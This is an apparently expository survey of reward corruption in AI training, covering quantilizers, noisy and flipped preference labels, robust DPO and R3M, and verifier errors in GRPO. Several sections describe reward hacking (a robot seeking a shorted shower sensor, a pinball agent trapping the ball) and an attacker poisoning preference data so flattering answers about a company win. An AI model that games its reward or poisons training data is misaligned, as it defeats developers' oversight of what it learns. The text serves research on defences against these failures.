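Best-of-N gets riskier as N grows because the limit on how much more likely a response can become grows too. A quantilizer fixes this limit in advance. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the method in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer ranks the reference policy's responses by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of these at random:

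- new probability of y = (reference probability of y) / q, if y is in the top fraction q
- new probability of y = 0 otherwise

The quantilizer makes no response more than 1/q times as likely as before. The corrupt responses together had probability ε, so it returns a corrupt response with probability at most ε/q. If ε is 1%, that limit is 2% for the top half, 10% for the top tenth, and 100% for the top 1%, where it no longer guarantees anything.

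The guarantee holds whatever scores the corrupt responses have, even if an opponent who knows the method chose those scores. It also limits the damage. As MIRI reports, Taylor showed that the expected damage from choosing from the top 10% is at most 10 times that from using the reference policy, and from the top 1% at most 100 times.

No other policy with the same limit on probabilities achieves a higher average proxy reward than the quantilizer. If a policy can raise each response to at most 1/q times its original probability, it maximizes the average by raising the top-scoring response to its limit, then the next one, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. That happens when the whole top fraction q has reached its limit, which gives the quantilizer.

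A limit on KL divergence protects much less. A quantilizer with q = 20% has a KL divergence of log 5, about 1.6 nats, and gives a corrupt response at most 5% of the time when ε is 1%. Another policy with almost the same KL divergence could give corrupt responses half the time. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so a policy can make a few responses 50 times as likely without raising the divergence much.

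In the example with normal rewards, choosing from the top 10% yields an expected true reward of 1.62, and the top 5% yields 1.72. Both exceed 1.53, the best result for best-of-N. But the top 2% yields only 1.33, and the top 1% consists entirely of corrupt responses and yields 0. Choosing q therefore still requires a rough idea of ε.

Sriraman and Block derive the same rule differently. They look for the policy with the highest proxy reward after a penalty for making responses more than M times as likely, and prove that it is the reference policy restricted to its top 1/M. They approximate it by drawing N samples and picking at random from the best N/M, which is the top 16 when N = 256 and M = 16. At ε = 1%, the 256 samples contain 2.6 corrupt responses on average, so the chance of picking one is at most 16%, compared with 92% for best-of-256. The guarantee now depends on M times the pairwise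 error rate plus a 1/N term, so drawing more samples no longer makes it worse. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-N to remain the dominant method where this property isn't needed, because M needs tuning just as N does.

Whether a quantilizer is the right choice depends on the direction of the errors. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) compares quantilizers with pure optimization and pure imitation of the reference policy. If the reward model never scores a response too low and scores the reference policy's responses too high by c on average, a quantilizer's true reward is at least its proxy reward minus c/q. With c = 0.05 and q = 10%, the true reward is at most half a point below the proxy reward. In this setting, some quantilizer always has the best guarantee.

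If the reward model can overscore any response by only a limited amount, as under bounded perturbation, the best guarantee comes from either pure optimization or pure imitation. If errors can be any size in both directions, only pure imitation has a guarantee. An enormous overscore on one response and an enormous underscore on another can cancel out in the reference policy's average, but a quantilizer may keep only the overscored response.

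Carey also tested quantilizers on two simulated control tasks and a pinball game, using human demonstrations as the reference. In the pinball game, an agent could raise its score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. On all three tasks, quantilizers earned more true reward than reinforcement learning on the proxy. The quantilizer with q = 1% did much better than imitation on one control task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other and in the pinball game. The theory offered a guarantee only for the pinball game. The trained networks only approximated true quantilizers, and they learned from a limited number of demonstrations.

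All of this assumes that the reference policy rarely does harm. Taylor also found that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, partly because the limits multiply. Ten successive choices from the top 10% can make one particular sequence ten billion times as likely as before.

### When an opponent chooses the errors

No method can do well if the opponent is unrestricted. Everitt and colleagues prove this for an agent that moves between states and observes a possibly corrupt reward from 0 to 1 in each. Any such world has a mirror image, in which a state with true reward r has true reward 1 − r instead. Corruption can make the observed rewards identical in both worlds, so the agent behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per step, so doing better in one means doing equally worse in the other.

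They measure failure by regret, the amount by which an agent's true reward falls short of what the best policy would earn. The mirror argument implies that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. In one of their examples, a house robot gets maximum reward in the shower because water short-circuits its sensor. The robot can't tell from the rewards alone whether the shower reward is false or the rewards for all its other activities are.

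Everitt and colleagues then assume that at most a few states are corrupt, which is close to strong contamination. An agent that settles on a single state can still do badly under this assumption. Suppose there are 100 states with true rewards of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. An ordinary agent explores them all and stays where the observed reward is highest. The opponent can make the state worth 0.01 look like the best and the state worth 1 look like the worst. The agent then loses 0.99 per step, even though only two states are corrupt.

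An agent can treat observed rewards as evidence about true ones and reason by Bayes' rule. For nearly any prior beliefs, this agent also ends up preferring one particular observed reward, and the opponent can attach that reward to a poor state.

Randomizing does help. Assume that, for any threshold h, at least a fraction 1 − h of the states have a reward of h or more. The agent picks at random among the states whose observed reward is at least h, and stays there. If a fraction ε of all states is corrupt, corrupt states make up at most ε/(1 − h) of those it picks from. Its expected true reward is therefore at least

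h × (1 − ε/(1 − h)).

The best threshold is h = 1 − √ε, which limits regret to 1 − (1 − √ε)². This bound is about 0.06 for ε = 0.1% and 0.19 for ε = 1%, compared with nearly 1 for the other two agents. Randomizing helps because optimization leads the agent to the states with inflated rewards. It would gain nothing if a state's corruption were unrelated to its observed reward.

Whether randomizing helps depends on what the agent randomizes over. In another example from Everitt and colleagues, one action leads to a good state and all the others lead to the same corrupt state. An agent that randomizes over actions nearly always ends up in the corrupt state, while one that randomizes over states avoids it half the time. The same problem arises in language, since a policy can word one bad answer in thousands of ways. A quantilizer over responses is safe only if the combined probability of all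 those wordings is small under the reference policy.

Everitt and colleagues tested the idea on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile showed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0, and one, two or four others were worth 0.9. Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. With four good tiles, it earned a true reward of about 0.01, while a quantilizing agent with a threshold of 0.8 earned 0.77. With only one good tile, the quantilizing agent earned 0.05, although choosing evenly between that tile and the corrupt one would have yielded 0.45. Results varied widely from run to run, as one would expect from an agent that picks a tile at random and stays there.

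A second source of information is a more reliable remedy. If the agent can also learn about a state's reward from other states, the majority of those reports is right whenever there are more than twice as many reports as corrupt states. One trustworthy place to check rewards is also enough, such as a laboratory where people carefully evaluate situations the agent has met. An agent that learns only from the reward in its current state cannot make these comparisons.

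### Low average error and high regret

Developers train a reward model until its average error on the training distribution is small, but this doesn't limit its largest error. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, investigate when a small average error is enough to ensure low regret. They call a data distribution safe if, for every reward model with an average error of at most δ on it, any policy that is optimal for that model has low regret. Here δ is a fraction of the range of true rewards.

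Every distribution that includes all possible responses is safe if δ is small enough. But the required δ is proportional to the probability of the rarest response in the data. If a response has a probability of one in a million, a reward model can overscore it by the full range of true rewards and add only a millionth of that range to the average error. Language models can write so many responses that most are far rarer than that, so no realistic amount of training could make δ small enough.

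For any fixed δ, a distribution is unsafe if some bad policy uses only responses whose total probability under that distribution is below δ. A reward model can then score all other responses correctly and still give these the highest scores. Fluri and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. The training data may contain many harmful answers with low scores, but hardly any in which a cat emoji replaces every space. A reward model could rate such an answer highly while barely increasing its training error.

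Collecting different data may not solve the problem. Suppose δ is 1% and there are 100 harmful styles of answer that don't overlap. Their probabilities add up to at most 1, so whatever data the developer collects, at least one style makes up no more than 1% of it, which makes the data distribution unsafe.

Even with a KL penalty, a reward model with low training error can lead to high regret. Fluri and colleagues prove this for RLHF when, for every prompt, there is some bad response that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to give. They measure error by how well the reward model predicts people's choices between two responses from the reference policy. These predictions are probabilities, so the error on a single comparison can't exceed 1, however wrong the score is. A response with a probability of one in a million appears in about two of every million comparisons, so its score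 barely affects the total error. In this respect, a low training error is closer to epsilon-contamination than to bounded perturbation.

Fluri and colleagues stress that their analysis covers the worst case. One harmful reward model makes a distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce it. They note that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and leave open how many of the failures seen in practice have this cause. Their definition in effect lets an opponent choose the reward model, restricted only by its average error. Ordinary training has no such opponent, but it still pushes the policy toward high scores, so the policy may find errors that nobody placed there on purpose.

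## Wrong labels in the preference data

Researchers most often apply epsilon-contamination to preference labels. An annotator sometimes marks the worse response as better, so a fraction ε of the comparisons is wrong and the rest is clean. *RE-PO*, a paper that proposes a method for training on unreliable labels, lists annotator errors, inconsistent instructions, varying expertise, and low-effort or adversarial feedback among the causes. A comparison has only two outcomes, so corrupting a label means flipping it. The damage depends on how many labels are flipped and which ones.

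### Estimates of the noise rate

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimated the share of wrong labels in five public datasets:

| Dataset | Annotators | Samples | Flagged | Estimated noise rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
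| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

They used Cleanlab, an open-source library that flags a label when a trained classifier confidently predicts a different one. A flagged label may still be correct, because the classifier can be wrong. A classifier that can barely predict the labels will disagree with nearly half of them, which is about what happened with SHP.

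The rates also seem to cover different kinds of label. Pan and colleagues train on single responses, each labeled good or bad. Three of the datasets contain ratings, which convert easily to these labels, but HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, contains comparisons. Its 321,600 samples are roughly twice its number of comparisons, so each preferred response was probably labeled good and each rejected one bad. A mediocre response that beat a terrible one would then be labeled good, and a classifier could reasonably disagree with that label even though the annotator chose correctly.

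Other methods give very different figures for HH-RLHF. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) treated 1.2% of its comparisons as outliers, and 10.8% in a dataset of summaries. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) tested assumed flip rates from 10% to 40% and got the best results with 10%. The estimates for HH-RLHF therefore range from 1.2% to 39%, and each depends on the settings of the method that produced it.

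In simulated tasks, researchers can compare labels with a known reward. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that, in two sets of human labels for a task with a robotic hand, 60% and 55% of the labels contradicted the reward function. Inattentive annotators who guess would push this rate towards 50%, and above it only by chance. A rate of 60% suggests that people judged the movements by a different standard from the reward function's.

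### Mistakes and real differences of preference

Annotators can disagree even when neither makes a mistake. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a true preference probability of 0.9 means one label in ten favors the less preferred response. Two independent annotators then disagree on that pair 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), and on an evenly matched pair half the time. The disagreement rate therefore differs from the error rate, although people often use one to estimate the other.

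Labels alone may not separate real differences in preference from labeling mistakes. If 74% of annotators prefer response A to response B, the true preference rate may be 74% with no mistakes, or 90% with 20% of the labels flipped. More labels for the same pair only make the 74% estimate more precise. Very easy comparisons can help, because nearly all disagreement about them must come from mistakes, but the flip rate on easy comparisons may not apply to hard ones.

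The distinction between wrong labels and differing tastes matters for people whose tastes are in the minority. Suppose 60% of users want short answers and 40% want detailed ones. None of their labels is wrong, and a reward model trained on them learns a slight preference for short answers. A robust method that discards surprising labels may discard the minority's labels, and the reward model then learns a much stronger preference for short answers.

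Asking annotators how strong their preference is gives some of the missing information. A contradicted "slightly better" label is probably a close call, while a contradicted "significantly better" label is more likely to be a mistake or a difference in values. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains reward models on such labels. Its method learns how large a score gap corresponds to each label and predicts the strength of held-out preferences to within one level about 85% of the time.

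### What flipped labels do to the scores

Suppose every label has the same probability ε of being flipped. A true preference p then appears as

observed preference = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

If each label has a 20% chance of being flipped (ε = 0.2), a true preference probability of 0.9 appears as 0.74 in the data. The log-odds, which equal the score gap in the Bradley–Terry model, fall from 2.20 to 1.05.

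| True preference | Observed preference | True score gap | Observed score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 1.10 | 0.62 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 4.60 | 1.35 |

If every label has the same probability ε of being flipped, the better response in each pair still has the higher score as long as ε is below one half. At ε = 0.2, small score gaps shrink by 40% and large ones by much more, since no observed gap can exceed log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. When a policy maximizes these scores, smaller gaps have much the same effect as a stronger KL penalty, so uniform flips mostly keep the policy closer to its reference model.

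Label flips can change the ranking when their rate depends on the responses. Suppose people prefer A to B 90% of the time and C to B 80% of the time, so that A should score 0.81 points above C. Suppose also that annotators flip 30% of the labels comparing A with B, perhaps because A is technical, and none of those comparing C with B. The share of labels favoring A over B drops to 66% and A's lead over B to 0.66 points, while C keeps its lead of 1.39. A reward model trained on these comparisons ranks C above A, even though the majority label for each pair is still correct.

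Mistakes that favour one side can reverse the majority preference. Suppose 60% of annotators would prefer a short response to a long one if they read both carefully, but 40% of this group skim and choose the long one. If the annotators who prefer the long response never err, the short response wins only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the comparisons.

Wrong labels can be concentrated in one topic even when the overall flip rate is low. If 5,000 of 100,000 labels are wrong, ε is 5%. If all 5,000 fall among 8,000 comparisons about medicine, 62.5% of the medical labels are wrong and the reward model learns to prefer bad medical answers. Epsilon-contamination allows this because it does not restrict where the errors fall, but a guarantee about average error would barely reflect the failure on medicine.

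Ordinary training offers some protection against wrong labels. The loss for a comparison is −log σ(g), where g is the score of the recorded winner minus that of the loser, and σ is the logistic function. The size of this loss's slope, 1/(1 + exp(g)), determines how strongly a label affects the gap. It never exceeds 1, however badly the label contradicts the model, much as Huber's loss limits the influence of an outlier. Even so, if the model already scores the better response 3 points higher, the slope has size 0.05 for a correct label and 0.95 for a flipped one, so one flipped label cancels about 20 correct ones.

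The limit applies to wrong labels but not to responses with extreme representations, which act as leverage points. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes wrongly ordered pairs from low-quality data points.

### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

If every label has the same known probability of being wrong, the loss can compensate for it. Chowdhury and colleagues developed such a loss for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The same correction works for reward models:

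corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss(recorded order) − ε × loss(reversed order)] / (1 − 2ε)

The recorded order is the true one with probability 1 − ε and the reverse with probability ε. When the corrected loss is averaged over these two cases, the terms for the wrong order cancel, leaving the ordinary loss on the clean label. Minimizing the corrected loss on enough noisy data therefore gives the same result as minimizing the ordinary loss on clean data.

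The correction does not weaken suspicious labels. The reversed order always has a loss g higher than the recorded order, so the formula simplifies to

corrected loss = ordinary loss − g × ε/(1 − 2ε).

The extra term adds the same pull towards every recorded label, including flipped ones. At ε = 40%, it adds 2, so the pull towards each label is between 2 and 3, compared with at most 1 before. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that each flipped label then does more damage, but correct labels outnumber flipped ones and outweigh them on average.

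The corrected loss is sensitive to the assumed flip rate, ε. If the observed preference is q, the loss infers a true preference of (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). With 10% of labels flipped, a true preference of 0.9 appears as 0.82. A developer who assumes 20% flips would infer a preference of 1.03, which is impossible, and training would widen the score gap without end. The same thing happens for a comparison that appears only once, if the network is flexible enough to fit it separately. The theory avoids this by bounding the scores. If flip rates vary between examples, any single assumed rate is too high for some comparisons and too low for others.

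For policies that are log-linear in a fixed set of d features, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the shortfall in true reward is at most of order

1/(1 − 2ε) × √(d/n),

where n is the number of comparisons. The data must also cover all the features reasonably well. Reaching a given accuracy takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as with clean labels, which is 1.6 times as many for 10% flips, 2.8 for 20% and 25 for 40%. Unlike under epsilon-contamination, where some error remains however much data there is, here the error shrinks to zero. The difference is that the method knows how the errors arise.

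The main experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues meets the assumptions almost perfectly. A language model completed film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They removed pairs with nearly equal rewards, took 10,000 of the remaining comparisons, flipped each label with a probability of 40%, and trained on the result. After 1,000 training steps, ordinary DPO reached an average reward of 0.88 and robust DPO reached 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. With a separate reward model and PPO, the correction raised the reward from 0.78 to 0.94.

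Label smoothing, a common alternative, adds the loss for the reversed order, whereas the correction subtracts it. This makes the model less confident. Label smoothing scored only 0.83 with DPO, although it helped with PPO.

The gains were smaller on the real labels of HH-RLHF. With another language model as judge, robust DPO raised the improvement in win rate over the initial model from 22.2% to 24.3% for a small model and from 45.8% to 51.2% for Llama-2 7B.

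### Giving each comparison its own offset

R3M, the method of Bukharin and colleagues, needs no flip rate. It assumes instead that most labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and that a few are outliers, and it gives each comparison an offset that can explain its label away:

P(recorded winner preferred) = σ(g + offset)

If the offsets were unconstrained, the model could fit every label without learning anything about the responses. The loss therefore includes an l1 penalty, λ times the absolute value of each offset, which tends to set most offsets to exactly zero.

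Training alternates between two steps. With the reward model held fixed, the best offset for each comparison is

offset = log(1/λ − 1) − g, or zero if this is negative.

The reward model then takes an ordinary training step with these offsets. Suppose λ is 0.2, so that log(1/λ − 1) is 1.39. A label that the model supports by 2 points gets no offset. A label that it contradicts by 3 points gets an offset of 4.39, which reduces the label's pull from 0.95 to 0.2. Every label with a gap below 1.39 has this same pull, so the offsets tighten the limit on each label's influence. On pairs with a clear lead of 3 points, a flipped label now cancels about four correct ones instead of 20.

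Under the formula, a comparison counts as an outlier if its gap is below a threshold set by λ. The method's estimate of 1.2% outliers in HH-RLHF is therefore hard to interpret, since a different λ would give a different share. There is some evidence that the offsets pick out doubtful labels, since the language model Claude 3 agreed less often with labels that received an offset.

Bukharin and colleagues prove a guarantee for a finite set of prompts and responses. If s of the n comparisons have an outlier label, the squared error of the learned rewards is at most of order

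(s + number of prompt–response combinations) / n.

A few outliers therefore add almost no error. But if they make up a fixed share ε of the data, s/n stays at ε as the dataset grows, and the guarantee no longer implies that the error will disappear.

The theorem sets the penalty so high that the offsets have no effect. It uses λ = 1/n in a loss averaged over n comparisons, which corresponds to λ = 1 in the formula above. Any nonzero offset then adds more to the penalty than it removes from the logistic loss, so all offsets are zero and the method reduces to ordinary logistic training. In effect, the theorem shows that the ordinary loss tolerates a small number of flipped labels, but not that R3M tolerates more.

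The evidence for R3M therefore comes from experiments. Bukharin and colleagues used three simulated robots, generated labels from the true reward with three kinds of noise, and measured the return as a share of what training on the true reward achieves. When they flipped the clearest 4 of every 64 comparisons, ordinary training reached 0.94 on the easiest robot and R3M reached 0.90. With 8 flips the figures were 0.84 and 0.87, but with 16 they fell to 0.09 and 0.21. Both methods thus lost most of the return when the clearest quarter of the labels was flipped, whereas DPO kept most of its reward on the film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped at random. The tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that which comparisons are mislabeled can matter more than how many.

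R3M also helped when there were no sparse outliers. In one setting, the simulated annotators followed the Bradley–Terry model with all score gaps halved, which makes labels less reliable throughout the data. R3M raised the return from 0.41 to 0.65 on one robot and from 0.67 to 0.85 on another. It also usually helped when annotators gave too much weight to the end of each movement. Limiting the influence of labels seems to help training for reasons that the outlier model does not capture.

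With Llama-2 7B on unaltered human labels, R3M raised DPO's win rate against the initial model from 59.9% to 64.1% on dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% on summaries. Each figure comes from 800 prompts, so its standard error is about 1.7 points. Another method trains once, removes the comparisons that the first model did not clearly support, and trains again. It did slightly better than R3M on summaries (62.6%) but worse on dialogue (55.1%), and it took twice the compute.

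### When an attacker changes the data

Random mistakes are spread over the whole dataset, but someone who poisons it can concentrate the changes where they do most harm. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026) let an attacker inspect all N comparisons and then alter up to εN of them. The attacker can change both the labels and the trajectories, which are the sequences of states and actions that annotators compare (for a chatbot, the responses). The paper calls this Huber contamination, but an attacker who sees the data first fits the definition of strong contamination.

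Since the attacker can change inputs, limiting the pull of labels is not enough. In its basic form, the defence has four steps:

1. Estimate how the features of the compared trajectories normally vary, with a method that tolerates outliers, and rescale the features accordingly.
2. Filter out comparisons with suspicious features.
3. Fit a reward model, keep the fraction 1 − ε of comparisons whose labels it finds most likely, refit on those, and repeat until the fit barely improves.
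4. Train a policy on the resulting rewards with a reinforcement-learning method that also tolerates corrupted data.

When the data do not cover all features well, Mandal and colleagues keep a set of plausible reward functions and choose a policy that does well even under an unfavourable one.

The guarantees depend on coverage. If the comparisons vary enough in every direction of the feature space, the policy's shortfall in true reward is nearly proportional to ε. Under two weaker assumptions, it is of order √ε or ε^(1/4). For ε = 1%, these three rates are 0.01, 0.1 and 0.32, before multiplying by factors that depend on the problem and can be very large. The √ε bound includes a factor of d^(3/2), where d is the number of components in the representation. With 4,096 components, this factor is about 262,000, so the bound guarantees nothing for a language model of that size. The theory also assumes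 that rewards are linear in known features, and the only experiments are preliminary simulations in a large grid world.

Coverage matters because an attacker can control every label on a rare topic. Suppose 500 of 100,000 comparisons mention one company, and the attacker may alter 1,000. The attacker can make the more flattering response win all 500. These labels agree with each other, so a reward model can fit them well, and the third step has no basis for removing them. The strongest guarantee excludes this case by assuming that the variation in every direction is large relative to ε. That assumption is likely to fail for many topics in a dataset that covers thousands.

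Trimming can also distort clean data. If one response in every pair is truly preferred with probability 0.9, and the method removes the 10% of labels that are least likely under its model, it may remove exactly the correctly recorded minority preferences. The remaining labels would then all favor the same response in each pair, and the score gaps would grow until they reached whatever limit the method sets.

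### When the flip rate depends on the example

Annotators plausibly make more mistakes on difficult prompts than on easy ones. Pan and colleagues call this typical of preference data but do not measure it, and direct measurements are scarce. Disagreement between annotators certainly varies across examples, since the Bradley–Terry model itself predicts more of it for closely matched responses. To show that the rate of mistakes also varies, researchers would need trusted labels for comparison.

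*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models this dependence. Its method, FA-DPO, assumes that annotators first form a preference according to the Bradley–Terry model, and that a distraction or a malicious change may then flip it. A neural network estimates the probability of a flip from the content and the relation between the two responses. This is more realistic than a single flip rate, but it makes the problem of the two explanations worse. An observed preference of 0.74 could be a true preference of 0.74, or one of 0.9 with 20% flips, and a flexible network can fit either explanation to each pair. A small set of trusted labels could help decide between them, and *CleanRM* (2026) combines noisy feedback with a few clean labels.

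A different loss function can avoid estimating flip rates altogether. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, use

loss = 1 − tanh(α × g),

where a large α makes the loss depend almost entirely on which response scores higher. The loss for a label and the loss for its opposite always add up to 2. If a comparison has flip rate η, its expected loss is therefore (1 − 2η) times the clean loss, plus a constant. As long as η is below one half, flips only reduce the weight of a comparison. If some reward function orders every pair correctly, it remains the best one whatever the weights are. The ordinary logistic loss lacks this property.

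The guarantee covers only the order within each pair, in the limit of large α. In the earlier example, this loss would correctly place A and C above B, but it would not determine whether A or C is better. It also treats every minority preference as noise and fails where most labels are wrong, as when annotators skim and the short response wins only 36% of the time. In tests on three control tasks, reward models trained with the new loss matched or outperformed those trained with the ordinary one. Muslimani and colleagues did not test the new loss on language models.

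Pan and colleagues instead look for labels that conflict with those of similar responses. Their method, SelectiveRM, matches recorded labels to the reward model's predictions, and a match scores well if the responses are similar and the label agrees with the prediction. It leaves out the labels that match worst, up to the estimated noise rate, and trains on the rest. With 20% of the labels flipped, its mean squared error on HelpSteer was 0.063, against 0.083 for ordinary training and 0.066 for the best competing method. On PKU-SafeRLHF the figures were 0.057, 0.089 and 0.062.

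In these tests, Pan and colleagues flipped labels at fixed rates, sometimes with different rates for good and bad responses, so the tests do not cover flips that depend on the individual example. They used the three datasets that Cleanlab had found to be nearly clean. They acknowledge that the method may fail if the noise imitates a systematic pattern. If annotators misjudge most responses of one type, the wrong labels agree with their neighbours and the few correct ones look like outliers.

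### How much error these methods can remove

A method for handling wrong labels can at best make a reward model as good as one trained on clean labels. None of these methods could have prevented the decline in Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiment, because every label in it was correct.

Random flips seem to account for a fairly small part of the problem. Chowdhury and colleagues' formula implies that 100,000 comparisons with 20% flips are equivalent to about 36,000 clean ones. Under Aouad and colleagues' scaling law, losing that much data takes away about 5% of the achievable gain when data are the limiting factor. The calculation is rough because it combines a worst-case bound with a fitted law, but it agrees with the modest improvements of two to five percentage points on real preference data.

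Errors concentrated on certain topics or types of response can do much more harm, and the methods help with these errors only while most labels for those topics or types are correct. When most annotators make the same mistake, the methods treat it as the clean signal and may discard the correct labels.

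## Random errors in scores during training

Wrong labels affect the reward model before the policy starts to learn. Other errors enter later, when a reward model or verifier scores a response. A program test may fail because the machine was busy, and a language model acting as judge may accept an answer once and reject it the next time. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors and calls an error random if its probability depends on nothing about the prompt or response except whether the response is right. In the purest case, the error is drawn anew each time the verifier scores a response, even one it has scored before.

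### Why random errors mostly slow learning

Suppose a verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. A right answer then earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.2, so right answers lead by 0.7 instead of 1. In general, the lead is

J = 1 − false-negative rate − false-positive rate = true-positive rate − false-positive rate.

GRPO subtracts the group mean from every reward, which removes the 0.2 that even wrong answers receive and leaves only the difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers. J is the rate at which the verifier accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts both equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often.

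GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the observed rewards, s. On average, the advantage of a right answer therefore exceeds that of a wrong one by J/s. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this means for training. If a is the probability that the policy answers a prompt correctly and η is the step size, then on average

rate of change of a = η × (J/s) × a²(1 − a)².

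The change in a, the probability of a right answer, contains the factor a(1 − a) twice. Training acts on the log-odds of a right answer, and the average update is a(1 − a) times the gap in advantage, because a policy that is nearly always right or nearly always wrong provides few contrasts to learn from. A small change in the log-odds then changes a by a(1 − a) times that amount.

Everything in this formula except J is positive or zero, so if J is positive, accuracy rises towards 100%, however noisy the verifier is. Rad and colleagues conclude that noise changes how fast the policy learns but not the final result. At a J of 0.5, for example, training takes roughly twice as many steps. Accuracy can rise only if the policy gives some right answers at the start, since nothing changes when a is 0. If J is zero, accuracy stays the same on average, and if J is negative, it falls towards zero.

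A KL penalty weakens this conclusion. Without the division by s, the best policy under the penalty multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(J/τ), compared with exp(1/τ) for a perfect verifier. If τ = 0.5 and the policy starts at 50% accuracy, a perfect verifier raises accuracy to 88%, and a verifier with J = 0.5 raises it to 73%. At τ = 0.05, both raise it to very nearly 100%. Rad and colleagues find the same pattern for GRPO, where the penalty makes accuracy level off at a point that depends on J.

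The same reasoning applies to reward models, which give continuous scores. Random errors that average zero don't change the average score of any response and only increase the standard deviation, s. If the errors have the same standard deviation as the true rewards, s grows by a factor of √2 and the signal shrinks to 71% of its original size.

### Experiments with random flips

Rad and colleagues tested the theory on Python programming problems. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 10,239 problems, using GRPO with eight responses per prompt and no KL penalty, and flipped the verdicts of the unit tests at random. The model solved about 12.8% of held-out problems before training. After 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs, it solved:

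| False positives | False negatives | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed at J = 0, as predicted. The prediction that all positive values of J lead to the same final accuracy has not been confirmed, because the accuracies still differed when training stopped.

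False positives harm training more than false negatives at the same J. The division by s explains why. When a policy solves a prompt one time in eight, frequent false positives make the rewards vary a lot, which shrinks every advantage. By the formula, learning then runs at 23% of the clean speed with 70% false positives and 52% with 70% false negatives. For a prompt that the policy solves half the time, the two speeds are equal. Rad and colleagues connect the difference with their formulas for late training, but that explanation fits less well because those formulas favour the opposite result: errors should eventually vanish faster when there are no false negatives.

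Accuracy in the last row collapsed much faster than the formula implies. For prompts that the policy solves half the time or less, accuracy should fall at most a quarter as fast as it rises with 70% false negatives. The actual drop was about four times as large as that gain. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing model writes longer responses, which the software cuts off and scores as zero. This would add false negatives and lower J further.

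Gupta and Joshi also report experiments on how much random noise stops training from working. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for all responses to 40% of the mathematics questions. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems; without noise, it reached 75.9%. When 50% were flipped, which makes J zero, it learned nothing. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4. A positive J therefore does not guarantee that training will succeed for a particular model.

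Plesner and colleagues compared flipping whole groups with flipping single responses. Flipping up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, while flipping only 10% of single responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. J is 0.7 in the first case and 0.8 in the second, so going by J, flipping single responses should have done less harm. Prompts that the policy never solves may explain the result. If all eight responses in a group are wrong, flipping the whole group leaves the rewards equal, so the policy learns nothing from it. Flipping each response in such a group with a probability of 10% produces at least one false positive 57% of the time, and a single false positive gets an advantage of about 2.6. These errors cancel over many groups, but they make each update noisier.

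The training setup matters too. El Mansouri and colleagues found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points from random flips, depending on the model. They trained with a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data, but without ratio clipping, which usually limits how much one update can change a response's probability. When they restored clipping in a short test, the noisy runs gained about 6 points.

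### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows the error rates, simple algebra removes their average effect:

corrected reward = (observed reward − false-positive rate) / J

With 20% false positives and 10% false negatives, the correction changes an observed 1 to 1.14 and an observed 0 to −0.29. Right answers then average exactly 1 and wrong ones 0. Chowdhury and colleagues' corrected loss for preference labels uses the same idea and has a similar drawback. The corrected rewards are 1/J times as far apart as the observed ones, where J is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, so at a J of 0.1 a single wrong verdict moves the reward by 10.

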